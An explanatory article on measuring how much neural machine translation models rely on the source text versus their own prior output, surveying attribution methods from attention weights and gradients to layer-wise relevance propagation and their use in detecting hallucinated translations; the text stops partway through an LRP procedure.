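# Measuring how much a translation model relies on the source text: token attribution and the entropy of source contributions

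## What a translation model draws on when it writes a word

A neural machine translation model is a network trained on large amounts of text. It writes a translation piece by piece, and at each step it can draw on the source, which is the text to translate, and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. How much it relies on each varies from word to word. A name or a number has to come from the source, while an article or an auxiliary verb may follow almost automatically from the words before it. Since about 2020, researchers have had ways to measure this balance, partly in the hope of detecting when a model stops translating and merely continues its own text.

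### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the network design behind most current models.

Take the German sentence "Anna schläft nicht" and its English translation "Anna is not sleeping", and suppose that each word is one token. At step t the model computes

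p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of each token in the vocabulary as the next output token yₜ, given the source x and the output tokens so far. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source alone has to produce "Anna". The model then adds its chosen token to the prefix and computes the next set of probabilities.

At the second step, "is" and "does" are both reasonable, since "Anna does not sleep" is also good English, and the choice constrains what follows. "Sleeping" is far more likely than "sleep" after "Anna is not", and far less likely after "Anna does not". The token therefore depends on both the source, which determines the verb, and the prefix, which determines its form. Generation stops when the model picks the end-of-sentence token, a marker in the same vocabulary as the ordinary words. The source text also ends with such a marker, which matters more than one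 might expect.

### Inside the Transformer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, originally an encoder-decoder model. The encoder network processes the source text, and the decoder network generates the translation. Each token starts as a vector (a list of 512 numbers in their base model). The encoder and decoder each have six layers, which update these vectors one after another.

Self-attention carries information between positions in the same text. Each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network compares one position's query with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with d the length of a key vector:

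Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the encoder, every source position can attend to every other, so after a few layers the vector at "schläft" also contains information from "Anna" and "nicht". In the decoder, a mask blocks all later target positions, so the only target tokens a prediction can depend on are those the model has already written.

Cross-attention uses the same formula to connect the encoder and decoder. The queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. This happens in every decoder layer, and the source affects the translation only through cross-attention.

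Residual connections matter for attribution because they let part of each vector bypass attention. The Transformer adds the input of each attention step to its output, and does the same for the small feed-forward network that follows. At the position where the decoder is about to predict a token, the vector began as the most recently written token, so the prefix has a direct path to the prediction regardless of the attention weights.

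A decoder-only model, the design of most large language models, has no separate encoder and no cross-attention. The instructions, source and prefix form one sequence, and self-attention carries information between them. Measuring the source's influence first requires identifying which positions hold it. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system identifies these positions by using a prompt in a fixed order (system prompt, transcript, translation instruction, accepted translation, current draft) and mapping each source word to its place in the prompt. The instruction tokens belong to neither the source nor the prefix, and they will account for some of the influence.

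Both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models are in use. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, describe decoder-only models as dominant, but their own encoder-decoder models, at sizes up to about 8 billion parameters, did as well or better on various tasks after instruction tuning. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, built one translation system of each kind from the same Llama 3 base. Most of the 36 systems submitted to the 2025 machine translation conference WMT used large language models, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Most measurements of source reliance date from 2020 to 2024, before this shift, and cover models that newer ones have overtaken.

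### The contribution matrix

An attribution method assigns each input token a score for its influence on a prediction. The scores for a whole translation form a contribution matrix, with one row per output token and one column per input token. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) scales the scores so that every row sums to 1 and each entry is a share of the prediction. It computes the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network while keeping its sum constant. A later method, ALTI+, estimates token-to-token contributions in each layer and multiplies them across layers.

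Here is an invented matrix for the example sentence. S marks a source token and P a token of the prefix.

| Output token | S: Anna | S: schläft | S: nicht | S: end | P: Anna | P: is | P: not | P: sleeping | Source total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | – | – | 0.70 |
| not | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | – | – | 0.70 |
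| sleeping | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.10 | – | 0.62 |
| end | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Each row describes one prediction. For "sleeping", half of the influence comes from "schläft" and another 0.22 from "is", which calls for an -ing form. Dashes mark tokens the model had not yet generated. The source total in the first row is always 1 because there is no prefix to contribute, so it carries no information about the model.

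Each column shows how much one input token contributes to each word of the translation. "Schläft" matters for both "is" and "sleeping", as expected, since English translates the German verb with two words. Columns have no fixed sum. The column for the source token "Anna" adds up to 1.09, and the one for the source's end-of-sentence token to 0.44. To compare columns fairly, Voita and colleagues first divide each entry by the source total of its row, so that the early rows, where the source has more influence, do not count for more. In their English–French model, the end-of-sentence token then contributed much more than any other source token, unlike in the invented table. They suggest that the model may use this token to track the distance to the end of the sentence or to pick up the sentence's overall tone, but they did not test either idea.

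Research in this field mainly uses two summaries of a row. The total source contribution is the share of the prediction that falls on all source tokens together, and it measures how much the model relied on the source relative to the prefix. The entropy of source contributions measures how widely that share spreads over the individual source tokens. The total alone can't distinguish the rows for "is" and "not", which both have a source total of 0.70. For "not", about 81% of the source's share falls on the single token "nicht", which gives a low entropy. For "is", the largest source token holds only 43% and the rest is scattered, which gives a higher entropy. The entropy calculation first rescales the source tokens' shares to sum to 1, so it doesn't reflect how large the source's total share is. A row can therefore have low entropy even when the source contributes little to the prediction.

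### Fluent output that the source does not support

Measuring how much a model relies on the source is useful in practice because a fluent translation can have little to do with its source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of a German sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. Their model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

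A hallucination is a translation partly or wholly unrelated to the source. Guerreiro and colleagues call it fully detached when none of it has support in the source, and strongly detached when a little does, as when a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. They also count oscillatory hallucinations, in which the output repeats words or phrases. They don't count omissions. They also exclude wrong names and dates, because a wrong name is still an attempt to translate something in the source. Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations for them, most of which automatic detectors had flagged as suspicious. Of these, 294 were hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached, 86 oscillatory), 1,073 had other errors, and 2,048 were correct.

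The term "hallucination" has since come to cover more kinds of error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces its use from translations unrelated to their source to summaries containing anything the document does not support, even if it is true. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), which studies general-purpose language models, also counts output in the wrong language and refusals to translate. Hallucination rates from papers with such different definitions are not comparable, and a refusal may well have a different cause from a translation unrelated to its source.

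Voita and colleagues report that researchers usually blamed hallucination on too strong an influence of the prefix, which leads the model to produce likely English that is no longer based on the German. The evidence at the time was indirect. Extra components that regulate the flow from source and prefix improved translation, which suggests that ordinary models balance the two badly, and some hallucinating models had put nearly all their attention on punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) sets the prefix hypothesis beside two others. One is that the model relies on a few source tokens throughout, and the other is that the pattern of source contributions barely changes from step to step. The total source contribution bears on the prefix hypothesis, but the other two concern the distribution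 within the source, so the total alone could not show which explanation is right.

Scores for output quality do not show how much a model relied on the source either. They are computed from texts, usually the source and the translation and sometimes a human reference, so they hold no information about which tokens influenced the prediction. Older scores also often missed hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE, a leading quality score that needs no reference translation, caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the model's uncertainty, although it did well on ordinary errors.

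Current systems make subtler errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), from a commercial translation provider, describes additions of only a word or two that fit the context so well that the company's own quality models rated some of the translations as good. In one case, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea as the program's owner. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its latest translation models, found omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world outputs from the previous generation; the new models cut that share by 74%. Tencent's evaluation tool uses a language model to list each error by type, so automatic evaluation can now identify an unsupported phrase. Tracing that phrase to its origin in the input is a separate task, and is the aim of attribution.

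### Influence, faithfulness and correctness

A contribution matrix is an estimate, and a convincing one may be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work often conflated the two. The invented matrix above is very plausible because it links "sleeping" to "schläft" and "not" to "nicht", as any bilingual reader would, but this is no evidence that it is faithful. A real model might have recovered "sleeping" largely from the encoder position for the end marker, and a faithful matrix would then look odd.

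Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, Ferrando's 2021 overview, describes word alignment as a common way to evaluate attribution methods. Annotators mark which source word corresponds to which target word, and a method scores well if its matrix agrees. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Poor agreement may still be a useful warning sign, because a competent model presumably does use "nicht" to write "not", but a method gets no credit for correctly showing that a model used the wrong word.

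Plausibility can also be a property of the model's behaviour. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) identify the context a model relied on for a given word and compare it with the context human annotators marked as relevant. A mismatch could mean that the model translated for the wrong reason or that the attribution was unfaithful, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Faithfulness has no direct test, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that the problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such variation, and argued for asking how faithful a method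 is on a particular model and task instead of whether it is faithful.

Even a perfectly faithful matrix would measure each token's influence on a prediction, not whether the translation is correct. A model that misreads a German surname and writes the wrong English one may have relied almost entirely on the source. A correct word may also depend almost entirely on the prefix, as when it completes a fixed English phrase. In the North Korea example, no token in the English sentence names the country, so the association presumably came from the model's training, which the matrix has no column for. Since each row must still sum to 1, an attribution method would divide the prediction among the tokens that were present. It might well give most of it to "nuclear" and "missile", which would make the source total high for a word that the source does not contain.

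## Attention weights, gradients and deletion as measures of contribution

The cheapest way to fill in a contribution matrix is to reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. In an encoder-decoder model, these are the cross-attention weights. Each layer contains several attention heads, which apply the attention formula in parallel with different learned matrices, so researchers usually average over the H heads:

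A(t, j) = (1/H) Σₕ αₕ(t, j)

αₕ(t, j) is the weight that head h gives to source position j when the model predicts output token t. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) takes these weights from the last decoder layer, while *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) averages them over all layers as well as over heads. A score of 0.4 means the heads gave that position 40% of their weight on average.

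Cross-attention weights cover only the source tokens, not the prefix. They sum to 1 for each output token, so they resemble shares of the prediction, but the source total is always 1 and can't show how much the model relies on the source. Their entropy is still measurable, but it may be misleading for reasons given below.

Another limitation, according to Ding and colleagues, is that the model computes its attention before it picks the output token. The attention weights after "Anna" are therefore the same for the candidates "is" and "does", though the two probably depend on the source in different ways.

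### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention head passes on a weighted sum of vectors, and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to that sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

output(t) = Σⱼ α(t, j) f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head's learned transformations. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, nearly seven times as much. They therefore propose measuring the length of the product, ‖α(t, j) f(xⱼ)‖.

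In BERT, an encoder-only language model, earlier researchers had found surprisingly large attention weights on separator tokens, which mark the boundaries between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these tokens tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separators contributed little. The length of the weighted vector is still an incomplete measure, because long vectors can cancel each other out and it ignores the residual connection. ALTI+ addresses both problems by decomposing each layer's whole output.

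### Attention to the end-of-sentence token

Translation models show a similar pattern. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a six-layer German–English Transformer five times from different random starting points. In each model, the value vector of one common source token was almost zero. This token was the end-of-sentence marker in four models and the final full stop in the fifth. The models attended heavily to it when predicting words that follow easily from the prefix, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and".

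The weights of a cross-attention head must sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero. The head can still add very little from the source if most of its weight falls on a vector of almost zero length. The prefix then dominates, because the residual connection carries its information past cross-attention.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, tested this idea by estimating how much of each cross-attention block's output came through the residual connection. In their German–English model, this share correlated strongly with the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token in almost every layer, and most strongly in the last layers. They conclude that the model uses the token to skip the source. This correlation is expected when the token's value vector is close to zero, because any weight on the token reduces the weight on the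 others. The near-zero vectors are therefore probably stronger evidence than the correlation.

Heavy attention to the end of the source can therefore mean that the model is barely using the source. This fits the older reports of the same attention pattern in hallucinating models. The entropy of attention weights is also hard to interpret as a result, because it is low both when 90% of the weight falls on the end marker and when the model concentrates on one informative word.

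The finding seems to conflict with the LRP result of Voita and colleagues, in which the end-of-sentence token contributed more than any other source token. The two studies used different language pairs and methods, and they measured different things. Ferrando and colleagues' correlation concerns the encoder's final vector at that position, while LRP traces influence back to the input token, which can also affect the translation through other encoder positions. This difference might reconcile the results, but neither paper establishes whether it does.

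### Gradient saliency

A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly. The input here is the token's embedding eⱼ, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. The saliency of token j for output token t is the length of the gradient of the output token's probability:

S(t, j) = ‖∂p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ∂eⱼ‖₂

If each embedding has 512 numbers, the gradient also has 512 components, and the norm ‖·‖₂ combines them into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, also tried averaging the components, but the norm always gave better results in their tests. One backward pass through the network per output token scores all input tokens, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà showed that these can include the prefix.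 Unlike attention weights, the scores depend on which output token is being explained.

A high saliency means that the prediction is sensitive to the token. The norm is never negative, so it does not show whether the token made the output more or less likely. Ding and colleagues keep the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. This product, often called input × gradient, is a linear estimate of how far the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It therefore approximates the effect of deleting the token and takes little computation.

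The estimate can be poor because a neural network is far from linear. The worst case is saturation, when a model gives "not" a probability close to 1. A slight change to the embedding of "nicht" then hardly affects that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even though the prediction depends on "nicht". Ding and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several copies of the input, each with random noise added to the embeddings. This more than halved the word alignment error rate of input × gradient on their German–English Transformer, but it requires one backward pass for every noisy copy.

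### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input. If e is the full set of input embeddings and e′ the baseline, the score is

IG(t, j) = (eⱼ − e′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [∂p(yₜ) / ∂eⱼ at e′ + a(e − e′)] da

where a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and the dot adds up the products over the embedding dimensions.

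Suppose a toy model takes one number, x, and outputs 2x until x reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, so saliency assigns the input a score of zero. Between 0 and 1, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 1. Multiplying this average by the distance of 1 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients scores, summed over all inputs, always equal the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, completeness among them. This is a mathematical reason to prefer the method, but it does not guarantee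 that the baseline makes sense for translation.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, also applied it to an older, non-Transformer translation system. Its baseline sets the embeddings of all tokens to zero except for the start and end markers. Those markers are then identical in the baseline and the real input, so eⱼ − e′ⱼ is zero and they can never receive any credit. This choice of baseline builds in a significant assumption, given the disagreement over the end-of-sentence token.

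The integral has no exact solution for a deep network, so implementations approximate it with a sum over many small steps. The translation experiment needed 100 to 1,000 steps, each with its own gradient computation. A 20-token translation therefore takes 2,000 to 20,000 gradient computations, compared with 20 for plain saliency. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) applies integrated gradients to an English–French Transformer and produces a full contribution matrix for the source. Some entries are negative because the source word made the output word less likely.

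### Deleting tokens

Deletion, also called erasure or occlusion, measures the effect of a token by removing it and running the model again:

D(t, j) = p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − p(yₜ | the same input without token j)

Deletion gives a score that is easy to understand: the drop in an output token's probability when a token is removed. With the finished translation held fixed, one extra run per deleted token gives its effect on every output token. This takes little compute for a single sentence but adds up over a large dataset, especially for methods that remove many combinations of tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left many such methods out of their 2026 comparison because of the compute they require.

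Deletion scores can overlap because tokens do not act independently. In the running example, suppose the model gives "sleeping" a probability of 0.90 (all numbers here are invented). Without "schläft" the probability falls to 0.05, and without "is" in the prefix it falls to 0.30. The drops are 0.85 and 0.60, which add up to 1.45, more than the original 0.90. Both tokens are necessary for the high probability, so deletion counts much of the same effect twice.

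Deletion can underestimate the contribution of redundant tokens. If a contract gives a sum as "500 (five hundred)", the model can still write the number correctly when either version is deleted. Both versions then score about zero, although the model needs one of them.

Deleting a token may also leave a sentence that is ungrammatical or means something else, so part of the drop may reflect the model's response to unusual input. The deletion also changes the queries and keys of the remaining tokens, and therefore the whole attention pattern.

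### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a more limited intervention to avoid that last problem. Value zeroing leaves the token in place and sets only its value vector to zero within a layer. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights in that layer do not change, but the token no longer supplies any content. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's output vector at position i with and without the intervention:

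V(i, j) = 1 − cos(zᵢ without the value of j, zᵢ)

A score of 0 means that the vector at position i points in the same direction as before. The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it includes the effects of the residual connection and the feed-forward network, which attention weights ignore. An end marker with a value vector near zero should also score near zero, however much attention it receives, because removing that vector changes very little.

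The original tests of value zeroing used encoder-only models and English grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the researchers hid "do" and checked whether "pictures", the word that requires the plural, received a high score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues later applied the method to translation models in both of their studies. It produces a matrix for each layer, which requires recomputing the layer for each zeroed token, and they averaged the matrices over the layers. The result measures changes in the model's internal vectors, which can't be converted directly into a change in the probability of the output word. A plain average also ignores how the layers feed into one another.

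### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Most of these scores can be computed for the prefix as well as the source, but comparing the two totals may not show how much each contributes. Voita and colleagues argue that methods other than LRP measure "an abstract quantity" of importance rather than a proportion of influence. Ferrando and colleagues likewise note that extending gradients to the prefix did not quantify the relative contributions of source and prefix.

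The criticism is right for saliency and deletion. A gradient norm is a rate of change, and the rates need not add up to any particular total. Deletion scores are probabilities, but their sum can be far above or below the probability of the word, as the examples show. Integrated gradients are a partial exception, because completeness fixes their sum. If the baseline removes both source and prefix, the signed scores divide a definite quantity between the source and the prefix. But some scores may be negative, so one side can receive more than 100%, and the common practice of taking the norm over the embedding dimensions destroys completeness.

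Dividing every score by the row's total makes any set of non-negative scores sum to 1. This puts output tokens on a common scale and makes it possible to compute a source total and an entropy, but it does not make the total meaningful. Suppose a programmer stores the source embeddings at half their size and doubles them as they enter the encoder. The model's translations stay the same, but the gradients with respect to the stored embeddings double. If the source and prefix gradient norms were 0.6 and 0.4 before the change, the source share would rise from 60% to 75%. Input × gradient avoids this problem because the smaller embedding cancels the larger gradient.

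Rescaling also can't recover information missing from the scores. In the contract example, if both versions of the number score zero and a prefix token scores 0.05, rescaling gives that token 100% of the influence. Similarly, the tiny gradients of a saturated prediction sum to 1 after rescaling, just as informative gradients do.

The rescaling method particularly affects the entropy. Ding and colleagues set negative scores to zero before dividing the scores by their sum, which discards evidence against the output word. They mention softmax as an alternative, but its results depend on the size of the scores. Softmax turns scores of 3, 2 and 1 into shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, but turns 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 into almost equal thirds. Dividing by the sum gives 50%, 33% and 17% in both cases. Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score for each output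 token to 0 and the highest to 1. This preserves the relative spacing of the scores, but the scaled scores don't sum to 1, so they are not shares.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a principled way to share out an effect that several tokens produce together. The idea is to average a token's effect over all the subsets of other tokens that could be present:

φ(j) = (1/N) Σ_S [v(S with j) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

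N is the number of input tokens, S runs over all subsets that do not contain j, v is the output to explain, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. In the "sleeping" example, let only "schläft" and "is" vary, and suppose the probability is 0.01 without either of them. "Schläft" adds 0.29 when "is" is absent and 0.85 when it is present, for an average of 0.57. "Is" adds 0.04 and 0.60, for an average of 0.32. The two values sum to 0.89, the total increase from adding both tokens. Two redundant tokens would receive equal values instead of both receiving zero.

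Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the number of token subsets doubles with each additional token. A source of 20 tokens and a prefix of 10 have about a billion subsets. GradientSHAP reduces the computation by sampling. It adds noise to the input, draws a random baseline and a random point on the path between the two, and averages the gradients.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values with a manageable amount of computation by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For each token of a reference text, the predictor stores a vector that represents the words before it. It then predicts the next output token by a vote among the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the output token. On two benchmarks for tracing answers to their supporting text, the method improved accuracy by 11 to 23%.

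This method would not carry over to translation as it stands. Its values describe the stand-in, not the original model, and a token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the output token. Names, numbers and other copied text could therefore get credit, but "schläft" could never get credit for "sleeping".

### Removing the whole source at once

To find out how much the source matters as a whole, one can avoid adding up token scores and remove the entire source. Ma, Li and Koehn (2018), in *An Analysis of Source Context Dependency in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with recurrent networks, the design that preceded the Transformer. They ran two copies of the decoder side by side. The main decoder worked normally. The auxiliary decoder received the same output words, but zeros in place of the source information at every step. It needed a separate internal state because a recurrent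 decoder's state retains source information from earlier steps. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

K(t) = Σ_w p_main(w) log [p_main(w) / p_aux(w)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The score is zero if the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

The results were mostly sensible. In German–English translation, numbers scored high, while prepositions and particles scored low. In one sentence, the first part of "electronics" scored high and the rest of the word very low, since little else can follow "electr". Longer sentences had lower scores on average. Five models were each trained on a different kind of text, and each scored highest on that kind. The legal model averaged 3.96 on legal texts and 3.38 on the Koran.

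Comparisons between models are less convincing. The model trained on software documentation had a divergence of 3.60 on legal texts, but its translations were almost useless, with a BLEU score of 1.9 (BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100). The model trained on subtitles had a divergence of only 0.96 on the same texts but a BLEU score of 7.0. A high divergence shows that the source changed the prediction, possibly for the worse.

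Voita and colleagues object that a decoder without the source may make a similar prediction even when the main model did use the source. For "gentlemen" after "ladies and", the prefix is enough to predict the word, but the main model might still have used the German. They describe the auxiliary decoder as trained alongside the main model, whereas Ma and colleagues reused the main decoder's parameters without further training. The objection holds either way, because removing the whole source is a form of deletion and has the same redundancy problem.

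Reusing the parameters creates another problem, because the decoder had never learned to work without a source. Ma and colleagues tested it as a plain language model and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Its perplexity was 44.0 on legal texts and 103.7 on the Koran, compared with 19.8 and 19.6 for a dedicated neural language model. Some of the divergence therefore probably reflects the decoder's poor performance without a source.

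Ferrando and Costa-jussà instead add slight noise to all the source embeddings, scaled to 1% of each embedding's length, and measure the variance of the output token's probability over many noisy copies. They then do the same for the prefix. This keeps the input close to normal and gives one score for the source and one for the prefix. In their example, the first piece of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, and later pieces also depended on the prefix. The two scores still measure sensitivity and need not sum to a fixed total.

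### Software

Most of these methods are available in Inseq, an open-source Python library for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues describe version 0.4.0, from February 2023, in *Inseq*. It offered saliency, input × gradient, integrated gradients (and a variant with discrete steps), GradientSHAP, attention weights and occlusion. It also included DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input through the network, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many perturbations. That version did not include value zeroing, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues were using it through Inseq by 2025.

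Inseq lets users choose whether to include the prefix, and the choice can change the interpretation. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a multilingual model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" ("his") for "her". By input × gradient, the English word "teacher" had a score of 0.03 for "zijn", while "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher that the model had just written, had 0.13. A matrix of the source alone would not have included the score for "leraar". The library can also attribute the difference in probability between two candidate words, which helps explain why a model wrote "zijn" rather than "haar" ("her").

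## Passing a prediction's score backwards with LRP

Gradient and deletion scores have no fixed total, so dividing them between source and prefix requires rescaling them afterwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead takes the score of one prediction as the total and divides it among the neurons of the last layer. It then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons that feed it, and continues until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* for image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels rather than the tokens used in translation.

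### The conservation principle

A neuron here is a single number in one of the network's vectors, and its portion of the score is called its relevance, R. LRP requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the prediction score f:

f = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (one layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (the layer below) = … = Σ R (the input)

Relevance travels down the network's connections in messages. Rᵢ←ⱼ is the message from neuron j to neuron i, one of its inputs. The messages from a neuron must add up to its own relevance, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives:

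Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ  and  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

A neuron with a relevance of 0.4 might send 0.3 to one input and 0.1 to another. If the first input also receives 0.05 from other neurons, its total relevance is 0.35.

These conditions do not determine how large each message should be, so the rule for dividing relevance also matters. Bach and colleagues point out that many sets of scores satisfy the conditions, and that some are not meaningful. Their counterexample divides the prediction in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The total is correct, but even an input that lowered the score receives positive relevance.

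### Dividing one neuron's relevance

Most neurons compute a weighted sum. Input i has the value xᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ, so it contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. (Many neurons also add a constant, the bias, which takes some of the relevance unless the rule returns it to the inputs.) The simplest rule gives each input its fraction of the sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

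Suppose a neuron has three contributions of +3, +1 and −2, which sum to 2. Dividing each contribution by the sum gives shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 1. The negative share belongs to the input that lowered the sum. The rule fails when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third were −3.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the shares would be 300, 100 and −399.

Bach and colleagues give two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator, so that it can't get too close to zero. The constant absorbs some relevance, and the total then holds only approximately. The αβ-rule avoids this loss by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

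Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions. zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. The ratio of two negative numbers is positive, so no message from a positive relevance is negative as long as α and β lie between 0 and 1.

With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive contributions count. They sum to 4, so the shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. With α = β = ½, the two inputs with positive contributions share half of the relevance, and the input with −2 gets the other half because its contribution is the only negative one. The input that lowered the neuron's value therefore gets the largest share, and it would still get half if its contribution were only −0.01.

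| Rule | Input +3 | Input +1 | Input −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 (large, for illustration) | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = β = ½ | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absolute size (the counterexample) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |

### First uses in translation

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply LRP to translation. This is a different team from Ding, Xu and Koehn, who studied saliency. Their model was a recurrent Chinese–English network with attention, trained on 1.25 million sentence pairs. They used the simple ratio for weighted sums and added rules for other operations. For example, when the network multiplies two numbers, each receives relevance in proportion to its value.

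Ding and colleagues used LRP, which can trace any internal vector back to the source and the prefix, to study individual errors. In one sentence, the model translated "senate" but left out "house". The attention weights pointed to the right source word, but LRP assigned more relevance to the end-of-sentence token. In another, the model wrote "the history of the history of the history", and the relevance for the repeated word came from the preceding "the" as well as from two source words. Case studies like these can't show how common such patterns are. Ding and colleagues also did not scale the scores to a common total. Each vector's scores add up to that vector's own values, so it is hard to compare the balance of source and prefix between predictions.

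*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to a translation Transformer to find its most important attention heads. This only required passing relevance back to the encoder layer under study, so the calculation stopped there and produced no scores for tokens.

### From the logit to the tokens

Voita and colleagues carried the calculation all the way to the source and prefix tokens, using an English–French Transformer of the base size. They used the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. For each output token, the procedure is as follows:

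1. Run the model on the source and the prefix, and take the logit of the top-scoring token. A logit is the raw score that the final softmax turns into a probability.
2. Pass this relevance down the decoder, layer by layer, towards the prefix tokens.
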